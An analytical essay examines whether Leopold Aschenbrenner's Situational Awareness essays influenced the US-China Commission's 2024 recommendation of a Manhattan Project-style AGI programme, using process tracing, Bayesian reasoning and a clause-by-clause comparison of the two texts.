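# Did the Situational Awareness essays shape the US call for a Manhattan Project for AGI?

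## The essays, the Commission and the claimed link

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence. He forecast that the US government would take charge of building the most powerful AI systems, much as it had with the atomic bomb. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) its first recommendation. Within about a day, people who knew both texts were saying that the essays had probably influenced the recommendation. The answer affects how much credit or blame Aschenbrenner deserves, and it bears on how fast an argument from San Francisco can reach an official document.

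### Aschenbrenner and his essays

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated at nineteen as valedictorian, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than humans, until the company fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak. He later founded an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, and later news coverage under that name usually concerns the fund. The fund lost most of its value in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*), and by November he was exploring ways to rebuild it, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

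The essays came out on 4 June 2024, according to *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a critical review of their forecasts. They fill 165 pages and contain about 50,000 words, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Aschenbrenner began with the growth in the computing power used to train AI models and in the efficiency of the algorithms, and put each at about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a tripling. Adding the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools, he concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He argued that very many copies of such a system could then automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which would produce superintelligence. In the introduction to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that superintelligence would give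 its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China could still compete for it. He therefore predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of AGI project of its own, which he called The Project.

### The Commission

Congress created the Commission by law on 30 October 2000 to report each year on what trade and economic ties with China mean for US national security. The USCC's *About Us* explains that the Senate majority and minority leaders, the House Speaker and the House minority leader each appoint three of its twelve members for renewable two-year terms. The Commission may hold hearings and ask the Defense Department or the Central Intelligence Agency for information. The statute, reprinted as the USCC's *Charter*, requires the annual report to reach Congress by 1 December and include recommendations, which Congress is free to ignore. In practice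 the report appears in November, as it did in 2024 and with the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025).

For the 2024 report, the Commissioners held six public hearings, took testimony from 59 expert witnesses and agreed on 32 recommendations, ten of which they singled out as the most important. The letter that opens the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) says that all twelve voted to approve the report. Because they voted on the whole document, this does not show that each of them was keen on the AGI programme, only that none of them objected to it enough to vote against the report. The law prescribes eleven topics for every report, from Chinese military doctrine to the safety of imported food. Artificial intelligence is not among them, so the Commissioners chose to cover AGI, and they also chose to put it first.

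### AGI, superintelligence and the Manhattan Project

AGI means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive work, but there is a good deal of disagreement about the exact definition. The Commissioners defined it as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added in the same sentence that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (The online list, the USCC's *Recommendations*, has "usurp" where the printed report has "surpass".) A system that only matched a competent person at everything would meet the first part of this definition but not the second.

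Aschenbrenner defined AGI differently. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of the series, his test was whether models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer and whether employers could use them as "drop-in" replacements for remote workers, which he thought might happen by 2027. He reserved the word "superintelligence" for AI systems much smarter than humans. The term usually means AI far more capable than the best human experts in every field, which is close to the second half of the Commission's definition. So the Commission asked Congress to acquire something closer to Aschenbrenner's superintelligence than to his AGI, although both texts use the term AGI.

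The definition of AGI was unsettled elsewhere too. In May 2024 a bipartisan working group of four senators acknowledged that there was no widespread agreement on what AGI is and asked Senate committees to work out a better definition, in a passage quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). By January 2026 the novelist Robin Sloan was arguing in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (2026) that AGI had already arrived, at some point nobody would ever identify.

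The Manhattan Project was the secret crash programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner recounts that a 1939 letter to the President from Albert Einstein, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, led to a committee that did little, and that the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several of the project's scientists later came to believe that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of the haste. A writer who invokes the Manhattan Project for AI therefore conveys urgency and faith in the state, but readers who know the history may also ask whether the rival is really racing.

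### Who claimed a link in November 2024

That doubt surfaced at once on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. On the day of the report's release, a user called Larks (2024) posted Anna Tong's Reuters story under its original title, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. One commenter, Sharmake, compared the proposal with the Cold War "missile gap", a Soviet lead that American politicians warned of but that did not exist.

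Other commenters discussed who was responsible. A user called sapphire wrote that "we", meaning the forum's community, had contributed to the outcome. Sapphire added that many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essays, that he had promoted them hard, and that "the background work predates Leopold's involvement". Another user, akash, agreed that the essays were "likely" to have been influential, but asked whether the community had made Aschenbrenner write as he did about a contest with China, and whether anyone in it had ever argued for an arms race. Habryka replied that a fair part of Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth came from the community and its ideas about AI safety.

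The thread shows only that informed readers found the link plausible at the time, before anyone had built a case for it. The commenters were arguing about blame, and most of them more or less assumed the causal claim. One of them, akash, conceded that the essays' influence was likely while making another point. Nobody cited a commissioner, a member of staff or a passage in the report. The commenters also belonged to a community that knew Aschenbrenner's work well, and people in that position tend to see his influence in a document that resembles his work, whether or not it was there.

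Even such readers did not all agree. David Mathers, on the same thread, had a gut feeling that it might matter more that Ivanka Trump, the incoming president's daughter, had shared the essays on social media. On LessWrong, a forum with many of the same concerns, users discussed the recommendation under the title *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) without mentioning Aschenbrenner. They asked whether large federal contracts would amount to a soft nationalisation of the leading AI companies, and whether China was racing at all.

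The newsletter *Road to Artificia* compared the essays with the recommendation. The newsletter directory InboxReads lists Jeff LaPorte as its author and society after the arrival of AI as its subject. Such a comparison can show a resemblance. Two months later, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to superintelligence, also connected the texts, but more cautiously. It cites Aschenbrenner for the view that the United States should lead a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and the Commission's report as an example of that view gaining influence in US politics. It does not claim that the essays caused the report, and it adds that the view had not yet significantly influenced military or industrial policy.

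### Four meanings of "influence"

On the forum, akash and sapphire seem to disagree, with one calling the essays influential and the other pointing to older work. Both could have been right, because "influence" covers several claims, and some can be true even if others are false.

The claim that the essays supplied the idea, and that the Commissioners would never have thought of asking for a state-led AGI programme without them, is false if it means that Aschenbrenner was the first to connect AGI with the Manhattan Project. *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, subtitled "How Could We Tell When AGI is a 'Manhattan Project' Away?", appeared in 2020, almost four years before the essays, although asking how far off AGI is differs from urging a government to race for it. Aschenbrenner himself attributed his material to public information, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip as well as to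 his own ideas, and Axios called the result a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley.

Although the idea was old, it could still have been new to the Commission's twelve members, and Aschenbrenner's own recollection gives some support to those who credit him. He wrote that he had talked about The Project with friends in San Francisco for a year, and that most were surprised because they had never considered it. If people that close to the AI companies had not thought of a government project, a commission that spends most of its time on trade, Taiwan and the Chinese military may not have either.

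A different claim is that the Commissioners or their staff already wanted a large federal programme and took only the wording from Aschenbrenner's essays. He had imagined officials in the Pentagon and Congress wondering whether the country needed "an AGI Manhattan Project", which is very close to the Commissioners' phrase. But Americans routinely compare large, urgent technical efforts to the Manhattan Project, so the Commissioners could have chosen the phrase independently. The Congressional Research Service, for example, was comparing the project with federal energy programmes in 2009. The Commissioners' definition of AGI is also quite unlike Aschenbrenner's, and borrowed wording there would have been much stronger evidence of influence.

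It is also possible that the Commission would have made the recommendation anyway and the essays only brought it forward. Because the Commission issues one annual report, the same proposal would then have appeared in November 2025 or later without the essays, a delay of at least a year. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to start asking about an AGI Manhattan Project in 2026 or 2027, but the Commission recommended one before the end of 2024. His forecast fits two explanations: he may have underestimated how ready some people in Washington already were, or his essays may have helped make them ready sooner.

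Finally, the essays may have made an existing idea respectable. Commissioners who already knew the idea, and had words for it, might still have hesitated to put it at the top of a report to Congress while it sounded like science fiction. A long, confident treatment by a former OpenAI employee, shared by prominent people, could have made them less hesitant. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a government effort might work, describes roughly this history, in which people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and it reached the mainstream with the essays.

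AGI had already been gaining respectability before Aschenbrenner's essays came out in June 2024. He wrote that during 2023 it had gone from a fringe topic that people hesitated to be associated with to the subject of Senate hearings and summits of world leaders. The four senators who wanted a better definition of AGI had published their request a few weeks before the essays. A commissioner who wanted to mention AGI in the autumn of 2024 therefore hardly needed the essays to make the topic respectable. Proposing that the government race to acquire AGI was bolder, and the essays could have made more of a difference there.

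## How to test whether a text influenced a policy document

The Commission wrote only one report in 2024, and nobody can rerun that year without the essays to see whether the report would have been different. Political scientists have the same problem when they study wars and reforms that happened once. One method they use is process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that each rival explanation would have left if it were true.

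Evaluators also use it to find out whether an organisation changed somebody else's decision. IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* is an interview about one such case, a fee increase by the Uganda Wildlife Authority. The interviewee says that the authority did not raise the fee just because a network had suggested it, and that finding out how the network influenced the decision was a better way to tell whether it had.

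Suppose that in March a retired engineer publishes an essay urging the government to run its own fleet of ships for repairing undersea cables. In October a parliamentary committee recommends such a fleet. The engineer's admirers believe the committee's staff took the proposal from the essay. A sceptic thinks they took it from a navy briefing they received in January.

### The four tests

In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, Van Evera (1997) named four tests that researchers still use, sorted by how certain and how unique a prediction is. A prediction is certain if it must come true whenever the claim is true, and unique if no rival explanation predicts the same thing. Later writers restated this as whether passing the test is necessary for the claim, sufficient for it, both or neither.

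| Test | Is passing necessary? | Is passing sufficient? | Example from the cable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | A member of staff follows the engineer on social media |
| Hoop | Yes | No | Somebody who worked on the recommendation knew the essay's argument before writing it |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | A dated email in which a drafter says the proposal comes from the essay |
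| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | A complete drafting record that gives the source of every proposal |

Failing a hoop test seriously weakens a claim, but passing one shows only that the claim is still possible. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports a claim, but its absence does little to weaken it, since most murderers are not caught holding the gun. Doubly decisive evidence, which can either confirm a claim or rule it out, is rare. Most historical evidence is "straw in the wind", which is too weak to do either.

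People often disagree about which test applies to a piece of evidence. Some historians believe American leaders conspired to bring about the war of 1898 so they could seize the Philippines from Spain. Others object that the leaders' diaries, private letters and official archives don't mention a conspiracy, to which the believers reply that good conspirators leave no records. The two sides disagree only about how likely the conspirators were to write anything down. There is also no written order from Hitler for the Holocaust, yet historians agree that he ordered it.

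Smoking-gun evidence can be equally doubtful. In December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II held a warlike meeting with his military leaders, and some historians treated it as proof that the German elite was plotting a major war. Their critics answered that the Kaiser often vented and said things he did not mean. If they are right, the meeting does not prove a plot, because a man of his temperament could be expected to hold such a meeting without one.

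*Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes* (Befani, 2021) relays plainer names for two kinds of evidence. For someone who favours a claim, smoking guns are "love-to-see" evidence and hoops are "hate-not-to-see" evidence. Such a person will naturally look for the first kind and neglect the second, so a fair investigator has to look just as hard for facts that could refute the claim.

### Bayes' rule

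"Necessary" and "sufficient" are too strong if one takes them literally. The drafter's email could be a joke, and the staff could have picked up the essay's argument from somebody who never mentioned its source. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the four categories altogether, because evidence varies by degree, and replace them with Bayes' rule. They use it in this form:

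posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare how probable two rival explanations seemed before a clue turned up, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the clue if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the rival is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A failed hoop test has a ratio near zero, and a smoking gun has a large one.

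Suppose an investigator initially thinks the navy briefing is four times as likely as the essay to have been the staff's source. The prior odds on the essay are then 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. The table shows the effect of each clue taken alone. All the numbers are invented.

| Clue | Probability if the essay was the source | Probability if the briefing was | Likelihood ratio | New probability for the essay |
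|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citation, and such reports cite one in ten of the essays behind them | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 19% |
| No citation, and such reports cite nine in ten | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 2% |
| Shared rare phrase, which no third text has | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 88% |
| Shared rare phrase, which the briefing also has | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 23% |

The missing citation is almost no evidence against the essay's influence if committees like this one rarely cite essays, but it nearly rules out that influence if they almost always cite what they use. An investigator can count the essays cited in the committee's past reports, though that count will miss any essays the staff used without citing them.

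The engineer and the committee both call the fleet "a lifeboat service for cables", which is a rare phrase. If nobody else has ever used it, the match is probably not a coincidence. If the navy briefing also uses it, the committee's staff were about as likely to copy it from there, and the match is almost no evidence of the engineer's influence. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how thoroughly somebody has searched for other texts that contain the phrase.

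An investigator who starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the text influenced the document multiplies them by 0.91 for the missing citation, which is weak evidence because the committee rarely cites essays, and by 30 for a phrase that the two share and no third text has. The result is odds of about 6.8 to 1, or a probability of 87 per cent. Had the investigator started from even odds, the probability would be 96 per cent.

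In *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, Befani (2020) considers a real case of whether one organisation's publication shaped another's strategy. Befani roughly estimates that large amounts of matching text would appear 50 per cent of the time if the publication had shaped the strategy and 5 per cent of the time if it had not. For broad agreement in content, the figures are 95 and 50 per cent. Starting from even odds, matching text raises the probability of influence to 91 per cent, while broad agreement raises it only to 66 per cent. These estimates are judgements, not measured frequencies, but the gap is reasonable because organisations working on the same problem often agree without having read each other's work.

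The rival explanation also has to be specific. Fairfield and Charman object to comparing a claim with its bare denial, because a denial such as "the essay was not the source" covers too many possibilities for anyone to say how probable a piece of evidence would be. Their example is a 2005 Chilean reform that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich. They asked whether the president had shamed the right-wing opposition into accepting it by appealing to equality. Government informants said the opposition had blocked the measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony about a thousand times more probable if the president's appeal explained the reform than if Chile's consensus-encouraging institutions did, since the institutions had not changed. It was only about twice as probable as it would be if the opposition had accepted the reform because its wealthy supporters had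 less to lose by 2005.

They acknowledge that nobody has a procedure for turning an interview or a paragraph into an exact probability, and that a number can make a vague judgment look precise. They find the numbers more useful when scholars disagree, because the scholars can see whether they differ over the starting odds or over a particular clue.

### Clues that depend on each other

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent under each explanation. Suppose "a lifeboat service for cables" appears in the report's summary, its fourth chapter and the press release because the staff wrote the summary first and then copied from it. Once the phrase was in the summary, it would appear in the other two places whether it came from the engineer or from anyone else. The second and third appearances therefore have a ratio of 1, and the odds are still 6.8 to 1. Counting the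 three appearances as separate clues worth 30 each would wrongly give a combined ratio of 27,000 and, with the missing citation, odds of more than 6,000 to 1.

The probability of finding two clues equals the probability of finding the first multiplied by the probability of finding the second *given the first*. Fairfield and Charman apply this rule to interviews. A former Chilean president and a finance ministry official both told them that the appeal to equality had forced the opposition to act. The two men and their colleagues in government would have discussed the matter many times, so Fairfield and Charman counted the two statements as one clue with a ratio of 10. Befani recommends the same treatment for clues that an investigator cannot separate.

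Independent clues add up, even when they are weak. Befani calculates that ten of them, each with a ratio of only 1.5, would raise an even chance to over 98 per cent. But adding up small resemblances between two documents this way is risky, because ten resemblances that all come from one shared source are worth about as much as one.

### Sequence, common causes and silent readers

Mahoney separates three things that process tracing can help establish: that an earlier event took place, that a later outcome occurred, and that the event caused the outcome. Dates help with the first two. The engineer published in March and the committee reported in October, but everything else published about cables that March also came before the report. The order of events is therefore a hoop test, which the claim must pass but which many rival claims pass too.

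A more troublesome possibility is a common cause, an earlier event or idea that produced both texts. If a storm cut several cables in December, it could have prompted the engineer to write, the navy to brief and the committee to open an inquiry. The essay and the report would then resemble each other even if no one on the committee had heard of the engineer. But a shared worry about cables would hardly lead two people separately to propose eleven ships at two named ports. Arbitrary details and copied mistakes are therefore better evidence of influence than a shared conclusion.

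Common causes also affect who reads a text. *Justifying Models*, a chapter on the logic of such inferences, shows that the four classic tests can be justified at least where cases receive the supposed cause close to randomly. But essays don't reach people at random. People who already worry about cables are more likely to read an essay about them, and would have been more likely to vote for a repair fleet even without reading it.

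Suppose, finally, that two of the committee's twelve members say publicly that the essay changed their minds. Public remarks will overstate the essay's effect, because members who read it and were unmoved, or who never opened it, have little reason to speak up. The two who spoke may also be wrong about themselves, or may like being associated with a famous essay. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the evidence as "this person said so" and asking how likely the person would be to say it if it were false. Befani warns against relying on witnesses who are on good terms with the supposed influencer, and against investigating one organisation's contacts while ignoring everyone else's. Asking all twelve members the same questions, including questions about the navy briefing, would address these problems.

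### The counterfactual question

By the usual standard, the essays made a difference only if the recommendation would not have appeared without them. This is stricter than showing that somebody used them. According to IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, process tracing can explain how and why a cause produced an effect, but it cannot estimate the net effect. Even a complete record of the cable committee's staff copying the engineer's proposal would not show that the proposal made a difference, because the navy briefing was in the same filing cabinet and they might have copied that if the proposal had not existed.

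The answer can also depend on the outcome being tested. The essay may have had no effect on whether the committee recommended a fleet, some effect on whether it did so in October, and a decisive effect on its use of the words "lifeboat service". An investigator who does not specify the outcome can easily draw a conclusion about the policy from strong evidence about only the wording.

No one can observe what the committee would have done if the engineer had not published the essay. Van Evera points out that every counterfactual prediction rests on a theory. Here the theory is about where the committee's staff find ideas and how often its members drop an idea that has no outside champion. Evidence about this could come from the committee's plans from before March, its earlier reports, or the conduct of a similar committee abroad whose members could not have read the essay.

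A forecast that also urges its outcome is especially hard to test because, unlike a prediction of an eclipse, it can help cause what it predicts. Suppose the engineer had also predicted that the government would have a repair fleet within three years. If the fleet appears, the engineer may have seen correctly where policy was heading, in which case it would probably have appeared anyway, or ministers may have read the essay and acted on it. The outcome is not what Van Evera calls a unique prediction of either explanation, so on its own it does little to show which is right. A failed forecast is also ambiguous, since it may have alarmed readers into preventing what it described.

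Influence is harder to show when the forecast was well reasoned. If the engineer had good reasons for expecting a fleet, other people were more likely to reach the same conclusion from them unaided. Evidence of influence then has to come from things a good forecaster would not have predicted from the trend alone, such as an official changing position just after reading the essay, or a peculiar detail that the engineer made up.

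### The traces each kind of influence should leave

The four meanings of "influence" make different predictions about the Commission's papers and people.

- If the essays supplied the idea, no proposal for a state-led AGI programme should appear in the Commission's plans or drafts from before its members and staff met Aschenbrenner's argument. Somebody with a hand in the recommendation should have met that argument in time, and some of its less obvious reasoning should have survived into the report. An earlier draft with the same proposal would sink this claim.
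- If the essays supplied only the wording, the Commissioners or their staff should already have wanted a large programme under some other name. The language should change between drafts after June 2024, and it should match the essays in unusual phrases, definitions or errors that no third text shares.
- If the essays brought the recommendation forward, there should be signs that the Commission meant to take up the subject in a later year, or to study it first, and then changed its schedule. People involved should be able to name what hurried them.
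- If the essays made the idea respectable, commissioners should have known of it earlier and held back. The change should show in how prominently they placed the proposal and how openly they defended it, more than in its content. This kind of influence could leave no trace in the text at all, so the evidence would have to come mainly from letters, minutes and interviews, including interviews with commissioners who say the essays meant nothing to them.

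## What the essays proposed and what the Commission wrote

The Commission's recommendation is only about 130 words long, while Aschenbrenner spent three chapters on the government's role in AGI. They cover security at the AI companies, competition with China and a government AGI project, which he calls The Project.

### Security and China in the essays

In *Lock Down the Labs*, one of the Situational Awareness essays, Aschenbrenner argued that American AI companies were leaving two things open to theft. The first is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the file containing them has the model. The second is what he called algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a company get a better model out of the same computers. He thought the secrets were the more urgent problem because the companies were already working out the methods that would lead to AGI. He expected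 the most important ones to leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless the companies tightened security. He estimated that keeping them secret could give an advantage equal to having ten to a hundred times as much computing power.

He believed the companies could stop ordinary industrial spies by copying the precautions of secretive trading firms, but could not hold off an all-out effort by the Chinese state. He cited an unnamed security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights even if the companies ran a crash security programme, and that getting the risk below ten per cent would take something close to a government project. He wrote that only the government can vet employees intensively, threaten them with prison for leaking and draw on the expertise of the National Security Agency. He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military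 bases, and researchers working in secure rooms under constant monitoring.

He supported this with an example from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a chain reaction. Szilard urged him to keep the result secret, and Fermi thought the idea absurd but eventually agreed. In Germany the physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly in early 1941 and ruled it out. With no published American figure to correct the error, the Germans turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed their project.

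In the Situational Awareness essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner explained why he thought theft would matter so much. He compared superintelligence with the technology of the Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's won a ground war in 100 hours. The two armies were similar in size, but the coalition lost 292 people while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI systems would do decades of military research in that time. Such a lead might even allow a country to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

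He wrote that China's government probably did not yet take AGI seriously enough, but that once it did, it could compete by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing the algorithms. In the previous decade, China had added electricity capacity about equal to the United States' total.

He also wanted a large lead for safety reasons. A country two years ahead, he argued, could stop for six months to check that it could control its systems, but one only two months ahead would be afraid to stop. He called the hope of an early safety treaty "fanciful". He expected that once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on what China built.

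### The Project

Aschenbrenner described the government effort in *The Project*, one of the Situational Awareness essays. He thought Washington might act after an AI system did something frightening or officials discovered Chinese spies in the AI companies. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site. AI systems would be automating AI research by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would exist by 2030.

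The companies would keep a large role. He wrote that the Project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization" and that the government might deal with AI companies much as the Defense Department deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. One possibility was a joint venture between the cloud providers, the AI labs and the government, set up "via defense contracting or similar". The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power. After the dangerous early period, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner. In a footnote, he called the arrangement "unprecedentedly privatized" for anything comparable to a weapon of mass destruction.

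He used the history of the bomb in this chapter mainly to show how slowly governments respond. Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and for months an American committee ignored a British report of March 1941 that had concluded a bomb was inevitable. He thought it was a mistake, and one to avoid repeating, that Congress and the vice president had not known of the Manhattan Project, and he suggested that the Senate should confirm the people in charge of The Project. His model for relations with allies was the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on nuclear weapons.

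Aschenbrenner both predicted the Project and argued for it. He wrote that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", and he repeated near the end of the chapter that the Project would come whether people liked it or not. But he also called it the only sane option and argued that if it was inevitable, "earlier seems better", because officials would need a couple of years to secure the labs and merge them. His recommendations in the other two chapters were more open. He wrote that the companies must secure their secrets immediately, that new computing clusters had to be in the United States, and that American labs had a duty to work with the military and the intelligence agencies.

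Aschenbrenner did not ask Congress in any of the three chapters to found the programme straight away, and he admitted that hardly anyone had thought about how to organise it. An official persuaded by Situational Awareness would therefore have had to turn a forecast for 2027 or 2028 into a proposal for 2024, and to find the legal mechanisms elsewhere.

### The recommendation, clause by clause

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission includes the recommendation in its list of ten key recommendations and repeats it near the start of the chapter it comes from, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. The recommendation is for Congress to "establish and fund" the programme, but it doesn't specify a sum, deadline or responsible agency.

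The programme's purpose is "racing to and acquiring" an AGI "capability". The word "racing" implies a rival, though the recommendation does not mention China. "Acquiring a capability" is how defence officials talk about buying weapons, and it leaves open whether the government would own an AGI built by its own employees or have a contract to use a company's.

The definition of AGI follows. The Commissioners wrote that AGI is "generally defined" in this way, but they credited no one with the definition.

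They then asked for two specific actions. First, Congress should give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Congress normally votes money a year at a time, and agencies can seldom promise to buy more than they already have money for. Multiyear authority lets an agency commit to purchases several years ahead, which would matter to a company deciding whether to build a data centre that will take years to pay for itself.

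The aim of the contracts is "U.S. AGI leadership", a weaker goal than acquiring AGI. The United States would lead if an American company built the first AGI and sold access to it, even if the government had acquired nothing. The Commissioners may not have noticed the difference, or they may have expected the companies to build AGI in either case.

The other action concerns the DX rating, which is the most technical part of the recommendation and the least familiar to outsiders.

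### How a DX rating works

The rating comes from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* traces the law to the War Powers Acts of the Second World War and explains that it originally let the government fix prices and seize private property. Those powers lapsed over the following decades, but the government can still require companies to fill its orders first. It does so through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which has two ratings. DO-rated orders go ahead of ordinary orders, and DX-rated orders go ahead of both.

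Suppose a factory can make ten large transformers a month. An electricity company has ordered six, a naval shipyard has ordered five with a DO rating, and an AI data centre has ordered eight with a DX rating. The data centre gets its eight, the shipyard gets the other two and waits for three more, and the electricity company gets none that month, even if it ordered first. The factory must also put the DX rating on its own orders for the copper and steel in the data centre's transformers, so its suppliers have to prioritise those orders too.

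The rating brings the data centre no money, and the factory still makes only ten transformers. Schadlow (2025), in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, judged that the Act had filled gaps in particular emergencies but had a mixed record of making lasting improvements to the defence industry. A DX rating for AI would have the same limitation. It could get a data centre finished sooner by making other customers wait, but new transformer factories would need investment from the contracts or elsewhere.

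The Commissioners asked for the rating to cover "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", a broad phrase that could include chips, servers, cooling equipment and generators, both for companies making consumer chatbots and for the government's own programme. A DX rating is useful only because it puts an order ahead of others. If most data centre orders had one, they would mainly be competing with each other and with the few weapons programmes that already have it. Congress would have to decide which orders qualified, without guidance from the recommendation.

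Aschenbrenner mentioned neither DX ratings nor multiyear contracting authority in the three chapters, so whoever drafted this part of the recommendation must have learned about defence procurement elsewhere. The drafter could still have taken the aim from the essays and added the procurement mechanisms, since Aschenbrenner said little more about them than "defense contracting or similar".

### The two proposals compared

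| | The essays | The recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Superintelligence, soon after AGI | AGI that would surpass the best human minds |
| Date | A government project by 2027 or 2028, superintelligence by 2030 | None |
| Who builds it | AI labs, cloud companies and the government, perhaps in a joint venture | AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others", under federal contracts |
| Secrecy | Essential, with secure sites and intensive vetting | No mention |
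| Safety | A reason for a long lead and for government control | No mention |
| China | The main rival once it takes AGI seriously, and later a party to a deal | No mention, though "racing" implies a rival |
| Money | Trillions of dollars from Congress | "Associated funding", with no figure |

Aschenbrenner's proposal and the Commission's are most alike in who does the work. Both imagine a national effort in which the government pays private AI and cloud companies through contracts, which is not how most people picture the Manhattan Project. But the Commission's own chapter is a possible source for this idea. It reports that the US government was meeting "leading AI, AI GPU, and data center companies" to discuss how to build data centres quickly and supply them with energy. (GPUs are the chips that train most AI models.) The list in the recommendation is very similar, and it adds cloud companies,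 which the chapter discusses for several pages. A staff member who had written those pages could have drawn up the list without Aschenbrenner's essays.

The Commission's failure to mention secrecy is harder to explain if the essays were its source. Aschenbrenner wrote that security alone was nearly enough to make a government project necessary, and he thought that a race without it would simply deliver superintelligence to China. A drafter working from the essays would have had to keep the programme and drop the main argument for it. Lack of space could explain some omissions, but the drafter found room for the DX rating and could have mentioned security by adding the word "secure". The omission of safety is harder to explain for the same reason. Aschenbrenner's safety case for a long lead was one of his less obvious arguments, so its presence would have been a good sign that the Commission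 had borrowed from him.

*America's Superintelligence Project* counts the Commission's recommendation among growing calls for the government to help secure AI research. That describes Aschenbrenner's position well, but the Commissioners asked for contracts and priority and did not mention protecting the research.

The essays and the Commission agree broadly but differ greatly in the details. On Befani's estimates, this agreement is only weak evidence that the essays supplied the idea, and the missing arguments count somewhat against it. The comparison provides very little evidence about whether the essays made the Commissioners act sooner or more boldly.

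### Shared phrases

The most obvious similarity between the two texts is the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Others had already applied it to AGI, so the match is weak evidence of copying.

The remaining resemblances are weaker still. Aschenbrenner wrote constantly of a race to AGI, as did many other people in 2024. He described superintelligence as "vastly smarter than the smartest humans", while the Commissioners wrote of systems that "surpass the sharpest human minds". The idea is the same, but it is hard to express without using similar words. The Commissioners' "AGI leadership" is close to his phrase "American leadership on AGI", but he used that phrase when reporting what the AI companies emphasised. If the Commissioners borrowed it, they could have taken it directly from the companies.

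The recommendation contains none of the essays' distinctive vocabulary. The terms "superintelligence", "intelligence explosion", "algorithmic secrets" and "model weights" are missing from both the recommendation and the chapter's long discussion of AI. The recommendation's phrase "sharpest human minds" does not appear in Aschenbrenner's chapters on security, China and The Project.

The word "usurp," an apparent slip in the Commission's online list that early press reports quoted, may be more useful for tracing the definition's source. An earlier memo or speech with "usurp" in the same sentence would very probably be that source. Aschenbrenner did not use the word in any of the three chapters.

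A search for the essays' title produces one match, in the Commission's chapter, which reports that Chinese experts expect AI to "raise situational awareness" among military commanders. The phrase has its ordinary military meaning here, a commander's knowledge of what is happening on the battlefield, and the sentence has nothing to do with AGI.

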